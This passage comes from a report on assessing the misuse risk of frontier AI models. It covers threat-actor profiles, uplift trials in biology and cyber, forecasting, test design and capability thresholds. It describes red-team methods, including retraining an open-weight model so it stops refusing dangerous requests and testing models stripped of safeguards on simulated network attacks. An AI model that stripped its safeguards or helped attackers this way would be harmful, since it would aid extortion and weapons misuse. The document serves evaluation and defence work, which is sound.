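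In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected harm. The scenario closest to the extortion group had one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks, but each attack was no more likely to succeed. If that is right, a developer that tested only whether its model made such a group more skilful would miss most of the danger.

This result is uncertain, however, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline range is 1 to 40, with a most likely value of 10. A simulated expert that predicts no effect from AI might keep the 10 but give a range of 8 to 12. The average would then fall from 13.5 to 10, and AI would appear to reduce the risk by about a quarter. Murray and colleagues think this partly explains why two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, became less harmful with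 AI. They attribute lower values for some quantities in the data-extortion scenario to the same cause.

The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommends using them to compare risks, for example to choose which to address first. The comparisons also need care if a scenario's rank depends partly on how a language model fills in a range. The figures also depend on the assumption that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. If safeguards worked some of the time, the developer could multiply the AI's contribution to the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past them.

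### Forecasts of biological risk

The formula works less well for biological attacks, because there are too few cases to estimate the number of actors or attempts. Researchers can instead ask people to estimate the probability of the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how the risk would change if language models reached certain levels of ability.

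In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models had several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the increase means an average of 1,200 extra deaths a year, and more if some epidemics are larger.

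Nobody can check these forecasts against events in a reasonable time. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would do little to show which estimate is right.

The institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, provided a partial check. It asked 77 people to predict the outcome of a laboratory trial comparing novices who had language models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

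| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median respondent expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. There were only 17 of them, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is a reason to include people with forecasting experience in any panel. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much newer ones would help. SaferAI's cyber estimates have not had a comparable test.

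After learning the results, 65 of the respondents again forecast the risk of a major outbreak, which this survey defined as one that causes 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, including by accident. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. People had been wrong by a factor of five about the group with language models, yet most changed their view of the overall risk little or not at all.

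The respondents also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Their median forecast for the risk of an outbreak was then 0.7%, a little over twice the original 0.3%. If all the risk came from people who lacked laboratory skill, a fivefold rise in the success rate should have raised the risk about fivefold. The smaller increase may be reasonable if laboratory skill is only one of several things that stop an attacker. It would also make sense if roughly a third of the risk came from people who lacked the skill, and the rest from accidents and from attackers who already had it. A developer should be similarly careful about using one test result to estimate total harm.

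### Sparse data and shifting baselines

There is more data on cybercrime than on biological attacks, but it is still poor. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish little about themselves and almost nothing about their failures, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The sources also disagree. Two companies that track ransoms found that about 30% of victims pay, while a survey by the security company Sophos suggested that 56% or more do, perhaps because it asked about each victim's worst attack.

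One uncertain assumption can change the result substantially. To estimate that there were ten ransomware groups, the SaferAI team started with 700 criminal affiliates and assumed that about 200 of them were groups of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of these groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both locked and stole files, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw. Other sources reported data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although that isn't quite the same thing. If the team had used 90% for the share that both locked and stole files, it would have estimated about 21 groups and twice the harm.

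The baseline can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. According to figures that Murray and colleagues cite, average ransom payments fell from $2 million to $1 million in a year. The Cl0p gang, once known for both locking and stealing files, now increasingly just steals them. If a developer released a model in such a year, total harm might fall even though the model had helped criminals. To detect that help, the developer would have to estimate what would have happened without the release.

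Earlier AI models also change the baseline. Suppose criminals' chance of succeeding at step 3 was 0.2 without AI and last year's model raised it to 0.4. A new model that raises it to 0.6 adds $35 million a year compared with no AI but only $17 million compared with last year's model. If ten releases in a row each raised the harm by 10%, the total would be 2.6 times what it was at the start. Developers should therefore publish both comparisons, because the one with last year's model is more useful for deciding about a single release and the one with no AI shows how much harm has accumulated.

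If nobody has ever carried out a certain attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any improvement still gives zero. The developer then has to estimate directly how many people would try the attack with the model. Murray and colleagues say their method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack.

### Whether the estimates help anyone decide

These results give critics of numerical estimates plenty of support. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described research on AI and biological risk as nascent, often speculative, and limited in the maturity and transparency of its methods. A figure such as $102 million can make such weak evidence look like a measurement, especially when people repeat the figure without its range. A developer can also change the estimate greatly by adjusting several inputs slightly. Setting each of the four quantities 30% too low makes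 the result 76% too low, though no single choice looks outrageous.

Quantitative estimates also give more weight to harms that are easy to count. SaferAI's models measure all harm in dollars, but one of the past cases listed for the data-extortion scenario is the attack on Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, after which the hacker blackmailed patients. The company's losses are a poor measure of the harm to those patients.

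*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues instead for numerical estimates, because a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, so people learn less from it. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, they know they have to revise their assumptions. Numbers also help experts see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may have different figures in mind, or may agree about the number of attackers but disagree about the chance of success.

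A developer that releases a model because the added risk is "low" has judged that the harm is too small to justify a delay or more safeguards. That judgement depends on at least a rough estimate of how many people would misuse the model and how often they would succeed, even if the developer never writes it down. Nobody can check an unwritten estimate, and the developer may not notice that it has assumed, for instance, that the number of criminals will stay the same.

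This is a good argument for making estimates, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to determine whether a risk is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues advise against basing deployment decisions on whether estimates exceed risk thresholds. That still seems right for biological risks, where the experts' forecasts are so hard to check. For common crimes such as extortion, developers can compare their estimates with real cases every year, so those estimates deserve somewhat more weight.

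Developers can reduce the false precision by rounding heavily and always giving a range. According to Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, Wisakanto and colleagues replace exact probabilities with bands that span orders of magnitude. In the extortion example, "probably between $10 million and $100 million a year" would be less misleading than "$34.56 million".

A rough range is often enough, because many decisions have a break-even point. Suppose a safeguard would cost $5 million a year and prevent half of the added harm. It would be worth its cost if the model added more than $10 million of harm. The example's estimate was about $35 million, so the safeguard would still pay for itself if that estimate were three times too high. If the range ran from $1 million to $300 million, the estimate wouldn't show whether the safeguard was worth its cost, and the developer would need to find out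 which quantity causes most of the uncertainty. The uncertainty may not have one main source. In SaferAI's nine scenarios, all four quantities contributed about equally.

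## Designing tests that match the profile

The estimate for the criminal group uses invented numbers and depends heavily on one of them, the group's chance of reaching valuable files once it is inside a company's network. A test can replace that guess with a measurement, but the measurement applies only to the people and conditions that the test imitates. If security professionals use the new model to break into a practice network in an afternoon, the result doesn't measure the chance of success for the group in the profile, which consists of five fraudsters with $10,000 and a month.

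According to Zhang, developers mainly use three kinds of test. In automated tests, a model answers questions or works on a computer by itself. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. Zhang also cites a warning from Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) that the results of red-teaming and uplift trials depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do. People often base decisions on a study without knowing when its assumptions no longer hold.

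### Turning the profile into a test plan

The test that most closely matches the criminal group's profile is an uplift trial on a practice network that the developer has built for the trial. Each part of the profile determines part of the trial's design.

| Part of the profile | What it settles | Choice for the criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Prior domain knowledge (P2) | Participants | People who know the basic ideas of hacking and can follow instructions, but no security professionals |
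| Organisational capacity (C2) | Individuals or teams | Teams of five |
| Technical sophistication (S1) | Elicitation and access to the model | Ordinary chat and coding interfaces, with a few hours to practise |
| Operational infrastructure (I1) | Tools | Laptops, rented servers and software that anyone can get |
| Financial capacity (F2) | Spending limit | $10,000 per team, including what it spends on the model |
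| Time horizon (T3) | Length of the trial | Up to a month |
| Motive | Incentives | A bonus for teams that get the files |
| Chain of tasks | Task and number of attempts | Steps 2 to 4, with many tries at step 2 and one at step 3 |
| Baseline for marginal risk | Control groups | Some teams with no AI, others with last year's model |

NIST gives several of these rules in its advice on chemical and biological tests, and they also apply to hacking tests. Participants should have the same expertise as the actor, and testers should check this with a preliminary exercise because people's descriptions of their own skills are unreliable. If the trial has to be shorter than the actor's schedule, testers can shorten the task to fit. A one-week trial could start with the teams already inside the network and cover only step 3.

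The plan leaves out step 5, in which the group collects the money. Testers can't extort a real company, and participants who don't risk prison won't behave like real criminals, so the developer has to take the figure for that step from real cases.

Testing teams also makes the trial expensive because it takes many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise at step 3 from 0.2 to 0.6, the developer would need about 23 teams with the model and 23 without, or 230 people. Detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would take about 2,900 people, yet that smaller rise would still increase the expected harm by half, or roughly $9 million a year in the example. Testing individuals would take a fifth as many people, but the results would describe somebody working alone.

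The number of attempts can matter just as much. Evaluators often report "pass@k", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, and Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and money an actor has. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 5% of them has a pass@5 of 23% and a pass@100 of more than 99%. A high k suits step 2 because the criminal group can keep retrying it, but the group probably can't keep retrying step 3, so pass@1 is a better fit there.

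### Novices on a screen and in a laboratory

Two uplift trials in biology, both published in 2026, show how much the choice of task matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. (This Zhang works at the data company Scale AI and did not write the actor taxonomy.) Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did all the work on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

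People with models did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The team describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

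*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial whose result most forecasters got wrong. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They were given goals but no instructions. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

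These results are compatible because the participants had different tasks. On a screen, participants succeeded by giving the right answer, which a model can often supply. In the laboratory, they also had to keep their work sterile and judge by eye whether their cells were healthy. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique is done. The models also often gave wrong answers about materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes.

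The laboratory participants did get some help from the models. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The ratio of the two success rates is 1.25, but the odds ratio is about 1.8, so part of the apparent gap between the two trials comes from how each team reported its results.

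The rest of the gap between the on-screen and laboratory results is real. If the models had helped as much in the laboratory as on the screen (an odds ratio of 4.16), about 23% of the people with models would have completed the core sequence, or 17 or 18 people instead of four. The trial's 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of about 17%, so an effect that large is unlikely. The models could still have doubled the odds of completion, because so few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

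A developer can score the trial participants as if they were threat actors to see which profiles the trials inform. Neither trial gave participants a budget, so the table omits financial capacity.

| Attribute | On a screen | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S1, though some had experience of testing models | S1, after four hours of training |
| Prior domain knowledge | P1 | P1 to P2: at most two weeks of relevant laboratory work, but half studied biological subjects |
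| Organisational capacity | C1 | C1 |
| Operational infrastructure | I1: a computer and the internet | I2: a fully equipped laboratory, with materials |
| Time horizon | T1: up to 13 hours for a task | T4: 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks |

The screen-based trial is most useful for profiles in which knowledge is the bottleneck, such as a group that includes a trained laboratory technician but nobody who can plan the work. The laboratory trial fits a lone beginner who has gained access to a good laboratory. It gives that person an advantage, because real attackers would also have to find premises and materials. Neither trial provides much evidence about the radicalised researcher in Zhang's taxonomy, who already knows the biology, or about an organised group that can divide the work.

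For extortion, tests on a computer are much more realistic, because real attacks also happen on computers. A practice network may be simpler than a company's or have nobody defending it, but the attack doesn't require a manual skill that the test leaves out.

The trials also help with decisions about elicitation. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. In the laboratory, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The developer should use the lower, human score if the actor in a profile is an S1 beginner, and the model's own score if the actor could hand the whole task to a model. Novices with models can also outscore a model alone. On a broad exam of very hard questions, they scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

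Testers can hide uplift by giving participants something the actor wouldn't have. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that models made a difference on every set of problems except one, for which they had given every participant the published paper behind the task. They suspect that this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. In a trial for the criminal group, giving participants a diagram of the company's network could have the same effect at step 3.

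### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss against a well-resourced attacker

Testing novices at a chat window isn't enough for an open-weight model, because a skilled attacker can retrain the model first. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They assumed an adversary with strong knowledge of machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This is roughly S4 and F4 on Zhang's scale. They also assumed that the adversary couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would gain little from its release.

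The team first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its abilities on general tests. The team then trained two versions to do as well as possible, one on biology with web browsing and the other on hacking contests.

On OpenAI's internal biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best rival open-weight models, and it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level in both fields.

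The comparison with rival open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rivals in the same way. But they could test only with the methods and tools of 2025, and anyone who downloaded the model can retrain it later with better ones. They also tested the model by itself, so the study doesn't measure how much a person would achieve with its help.

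A developer shouldn't reserve this kind of test for profiles of rich attackers. Retraining a model is expensive, but if the attacker publishes the result, anyone can use it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published non-refusing versions of many open-weight models. In the variant of the extortion group where one member learns to run an open-weight model, that member could download a version altered by someone far more skilled. The developer should therefore combine the two methods by having specialists retrain the model and then giving the retrained version to participants who resemble the group.

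### Compute budgets and a simulated network attack

When a model works alone, money pays for tokens, the small pieces of text the model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute found that bigger token budgets help with cyber tasks. Zhang concludes from this that earlier evaluations, which kept those budgets low, systematically underestimated what an attacker with a model could do.

More compute doesn't help with every task. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, its scores didn't improve. This may be because repeating a question can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, whereas an agent on a network can see whether a command worked and try something else.

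The institute's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, is one of the longest of these cyber tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up, in which an agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database by completing 32 steps across several computers. The steps form nine milestones, and the agent gets credit for each one it reaches. The evaluators gave the agent standard hacking tools and budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and ran the attack five times.

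The extortion group could afford a test budget of 100 million tokens with its $10,000, so cost isn't a reason to treat this test as irrelevant to small-time criminals. Zhang gives a price of $3 per million output tokens for one open-weight model in April 2026, which puts the total at $300. At ten times that price, it would be $3,000.

Skill is a better reason to doubt that the test represents the extortion group. Connecting the model to the hacking tools and keeping it working through a very long task takes skill closer to S3 than to the group's S1. For now, the test represents a gang with modest funds and at least one member who is good with AI. It would also represent the extortion group if a ready-made product connected the model to the tools. The simulated attack covers roughly steps 2 to 4 of the group's pathway as one continuous task, so the developer could use the result for that row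 of its table, but would still have to estimate how often the group gets paid.

### When testers have fewer resources than the attacker

Red teams rarely have as much time as the people they imitate. NIST asks developers to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the threat actor, and to close the gap as far as possible. Developers can make up for any remaining gap by giving the team other resources or an easier task, for example by allowing extra model access or dividing a complex task into parts.

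Suppose the developer can assign two people for a week. The extortion group has five people for a month, about ten times as much working time. The developer could give its testers a version of the model without safeguards and a working employee account, so they start at step 3.

If the testers fail even with this help, the criminals would probably fail too. If the testers succeed, the free account may be the reason, so the developer needs a harder test before it can draw conclusions about the whole pathway. NIST applies similar logic to proxy tasks, which stand in for tasks too dangerous to test. It wants them to be at least as easy as the real task, so that a failure is informative.

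A red team can also be too skilled to represent the threat actor. Security professionals know far more about hacking than the extortion group, so they may succeed where the group would get stuck. This is acceptable if the aim is to find out whether the model could help anyone at all, but the developer shouldn't enter the professionals' success rate in the group's row. Nor can it assume that their extra skill makes up for their lack of time, because a patient group may find an easier victim instead of solving the technical problem that a professional could solve in an hour.

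Tests of the model by itself often fail to match the threat profile in elicitation. Zhang records that Microsoft's policy commits the company to extrapolating elicitation to the resources available to actors, and that OpenAI's commits it to approximating the high end of what threat actors would do. A developer can do this by running the test at several budgets. If a model solves 10% of tasks at one budget, 20% at twice that budget and 30% at four times, the developer has little reason to think that 30% is the limit for an actor with more money.

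### Why tests rarely rule danger out

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the Canadian institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Failure to find dangerous behavior may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts or stopped too soon.

Even bad luck is hard to rule out as the reason a model fails a test. If a model fails all five runs of a simulated attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs, all of them failures. At $300 a run this would cost $90,000, which a large developer could afford, but the result would apply only to the network, tools and prompts used in the test. Tracking milestones helps, because a model that never gets past the second of nine milestones is more reassuring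 than one that keeps failing at the eighth.

Trials with people are usually too small to rule out much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials, including a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. Assuming Anthropic divided them evenly, the result wouldn't have been statistically significant even if three of the four people with the model had succeeded and nobody else had.

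A small trial can be useful if the researchers watch participants closely. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared beginners who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with beginners who had only the internet. The pilot was too small for a statistically significant result, but the researchers identified several points at which controls might limit misuse without hindering legitimate work.

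The usual way to show that a model lacks an ability is to give it an easier task than the real one. If it fails, it would almost certainly fail at the real one too. This works only while models fail the easier task, and NIST observes that leading models often match human experts on the easier chemical and biological tasks. When models pass, the developer needs longer and more realistic tests, with more expensive participants.

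Anthropic ran into this problem when it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes. Zhang reports that in the company's red-teaming, the model could speed up research but couldn't produce truly novel insights. Even so, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods.

A threat profile built around a state weapons programme is especially hard to test because a developer can't recruit such a programme for a trial. The programme's scientists could also do much of the work without help, so the trial would have to detect a modest saving of time among people who were likely to succeed anyway. A model's effect is much easier to measure in a beginner who goes from certain failure to occasional success.

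When OpenAI had a similar doubt about Astra's cyber capabilities, further tests confirmed the danger. One case doesn't show how often this will happen, but it is a good reason to treat "cannot rule out" as a warning and keep testing.

Danger from the extortion group should be easier to rule out, because the group is a weaker actor and testers can simulate its task safely. Suppose professionals use a version of the model without safeguards, start with an employee account and still fail at step 3 in all 100 independent attempts. Their success rate in that set-up is probably below 3%, and the group's would almost certainly be lower than theirs. Given what OpenAI found with Astra, the developer of a leading model shouldn't count on this result in late 2026.

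### Reporting whom a test represents

For each red-team exercise, NIST asks developers to record the risk it addresses, its goal, and the team's composition, expertise, resources, time and access to the model. For uplift studies, it suggests also reporting the sample size, how the testers chose participants, and how they kept the groups from sharing information. A reader could score most of Zhang's six attributes from a report like this.

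Researchers can also borrow medicine's well-established standards for reporting trials. Hong and colleagues followed one of these, CONSORT 2025, and registered their main outcome before the participants started, so readers can be confident that the team didn't pick the "core sequence" after seeing which tasks the models helped with. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a version of CONSORT for trials that involve AI, along with STREAM, a structured format for reporting evaluations of AI models.

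A report can follow such a standard and still leave out the threat actor, for example by giving the participants' ages, education and hours of work without saying whom they represent. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, does better. Before giving any results, it describes an adversary who has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, can query a model repeatedly through its developer's service, and has no laboratory.

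The paper's description of the adversary leaves out money, time and the number of people. The test also doesn't closely match that adversary, because the prompts draw on material from experts and on an automated system that keeps pressing the model to answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the results therefore represent a non-expert with structured help. Readers can account for the mismatch only because the paper describes both the adversary and the test.

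For the extortion group, a few sentences would be enough: "Two security professionals stood in for five fraudsters who have $10,000 and a month. The professionals had one week, used the model without safeguards and began with an employee account. The results apply only to step 3, and probably overstate the group's chance of success there."

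## Setting thresholds for action from threat profiles

Suppose a trial shows that the new model raises the criminal group's chance of reaching valuable files from 0.2 to 0.4. The developer must then decide whether that increase justifies delaying the release or adding safeguards. If it sets the threshold after seeing the result, it will be tempted to call 0.4 acceptable, because by then it has paid for the model and probably planned the launch. Developers set thresholds in advance to avoid this. Zhang describes frontier safety policies, which became common after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, as sets of if-then commitments.

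### From an actor's gain to a capability threshold

A developer can start by setting a risk threshold, which is the most additional harm it will accept. In the earlier estimate for the extortion example, 200 groups each make two attempts a year, and each success causes $1 million of harm. Suppose the developer sets its threshold for this profile at $20 million of additional harm a year.

Over 400 attempts, $20 million means 20 extra successes, so the overall chance of success may rise by no more than 0.05, from 0.043 to 0.093. If the model helps only at step 3, the chances for the other four steps still multiply to 0.216, so the limit at step 3 is 0.093 ÷ 0.216, or about 0.43. The model reaches the capability threshold if it gives five people with basic hacking knowledge, $10,000 and a month at least a 43% chance of reaching valuable files once they are inside a company's network.

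The developer then needs a test result that can stand in for this ability, because it can't run a month-long trial on every version of a model. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand. These are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. For the extortion example, the indicative threshold might be completing steps 2 to 4 without help in three of ten practice networks.

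Each of these conversions depends on assumptions. If there were 400 groups instead of 200, the same $20 million would lower the limit at step 3 to 0.32. If there were still 200 groups but the model also raised the chance at step 2 from 0.5 to 0.6, the limit at step 3 would be 0.36. A model that helps a little at every step can stay below the threshold for each one, so the developer should also set a limit for the whole pathway.

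### Why developers rely on capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung drew on other industries to ask how AI companies should make such decisions. In aviation, for example, regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI companies did not seem to use explicit risk limits like this. When they said which models would be too dangerous to release, they defined the danger by what the models could do.

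The main argument for risk thresholds is that they are more principled. People care about a model's ability to break into computer systems, for example, only because of the harm it could cause, and stating limits in terms of harm makes it possible to compare threats as different as extortion and biological weapons. The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Aircraft engineers can estimate risk from records of how often parts fail, but a developer has no record of crimes committed with a model it hasn't released.

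Koessler and colleagues distinguish between using a risk threshold directly, by comparing it with a risk estimate to make a decision, and using it indirectly, to work out where to set a capability threshold. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should play a more direct part. Schuett and colleagues gave NIST similar advice. They also wanted developers to assess how close a model is to breaching a threshold, since "not reached" could describe a model far below the threshold or just under it.

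The indirect method still depends on an uncertain estimate. If each successful extortion caused $3 million of harm instead of $1 million, the limit at step 3 would fall from 0.43 to about 0.28. But the developer can make this estimate months before a release, when less money depends on the answer and outside experts have time to dispute it. After that, testers only have to measure whether people can complete a task.

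A capability threshold can also go out of date, because the baseline and the number of criminals keep changing. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation at regular intervals, not only when it has a new model to test.

The hardest part may be choosing the acceptable level of harm, because the developer would collect the revenue from the model while extortion victims bore the $20 million in losses. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators ultimately the most appropriate bodies to set risk thresholds. The scope of the limit also matters, because if it applies to each model separately, a developer with ten models could add nearly $200 million in losses a year without breaching it.

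OpenAI's definition of severe harm provides roughly half of a risk threshold, because it sets a scale of deaths and damage but no probability. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Two people could accept those definitions and still disagree about whether a yearly chance of one in a thousand is "meaningful".

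### Developers' definitions

OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. A rewrite was announced in August 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but OpenAI applied the existing wording when it classified Astra on 1 September. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards.

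The table paraphrases definitions from five developers.

| Developer and threshold | Actor named | Gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Catastrophic damage from known kinds of chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significant help, as for CB-1 | Damage from novel weapons far beyond that of past catastrophes |
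| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | More frequent attacks with known threats |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without a person | Possibly millions of deaths |
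| OpenAI, cyber, High | None | Removing bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations | Many more attacks, which could upset the balance between attack and defence |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or planning and executing new kinds of attack from a general goal | Catastrophe from attacks on military, industrial or OpenAI's own systems |
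| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, cyber | None | Work that would take a team of human experts a month or more | Cyberattacks that now need such a team |
| Microsoft, CBRN | Ranges from people with a science or engineering education to those with a PhD | Significant uplift | Development and use of a weapon |
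| Microsoft, cyber | Low-skilled actors; well-resourced experts | Significant uplift | Highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. But it gives no figure for "severe", so testers can't work backwards from it as they could from the $20 million.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is the easiest to turn into a test because it specifies an actor, a comparison and a type of weapon. But "novice" can mislead. OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background, and so is closer to P2 than P1 on Zhang's scale of domain knowledge. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is an imperfect match for this definition, since only about half of its participants had studied biological subjects. A model that failed to help that mixed group might still help OpenAI's novices, who know enough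 to recognise some of the model's mistakes.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's definition describes only the operation and the target. OpenAI may expect an automated attack to succeed whoever starts it. If so, the actor's skill hardly matters, but the motive and the number of actors still do. The definition also leaves out a model that can't complete an attack alone but makes five fraudsters much better at carrying one out.

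### The same model judged against different actors

Suppose a developer will act if its model at least doubles an actor's chance at step 3. The figures below are invented.

| Actor | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Has the chance doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner working alone | 0.02 | 0.03 | No |
| Criminal group | 0.20 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Experienced syndicate | 0.90 | 0.95 | No |

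This model would not trigger a threshold written for novices or one written for experts, because only actors with intermediate skill know enough to use its advice and have enough difficulty without it to gain much.

The type of gain matters too. The syndicate's chance of success can't double, because it starts at 0.9. But if the model let the syndicate attack 60 companies a year instead of 20, its harm would more than triple. Detecting this increase would require a threshold based on attacks per year rather than on the chance of success. A developer should therefore choose the type of gain separately for each actor, instead of writing one sentence and substituting "novice", "group" and "expert" into it.

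Naming a more capable actor in a threshold can make it easier or harder to reach, depending on whether the threshold is a fixed outcome or an improvement over what the actor can do without the model. The syndicate reaches a fixed outcome, such as getting the files in half of all attempts, without any model, but it may never reach the required improvement.

### Which profiles the 2026 decisions addressed

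In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The two thresholds address different threat profiles. CB-1 concerns someone with modest scientific training who wants to make a known weapon, so the most relevant evidence is whether the model supplies the practical knowledge that such a person lacks. CB-2 concerns teams with expert support and novel weapons, and a trial with beginners would provide almost no evidence about them.

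Some profiles fall between these thresholds. According to Zhang, Anthropic's unresolved doubt about Claude Opus 4.6 in February concerned state programmes with moderate resources. A model might help such a programme produce a known weapon a year sooner. On the wording above, this would not fit CB-1, which covers people with basic training, or CB-2, which covers novel weapons. A model judged not to meet CB-2 could therefore still help experts.

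OpenAI based its classification of GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level, on evidence about the model's own abilities. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous leading model and used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists then set Astra to work on a hardened web browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

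These tests address a narrow part of a threat profile. In the extortion example, they are relevant to one way of carrying out step 2, exploiting a flaw in the company's software, and to some of the work in step 3. They don't cover choosing a victim, recognising valuable files or collecting money. They also don't show how much five fraudsters would achieve, because OpenAI's specialists chose the targets and supplied the tools.

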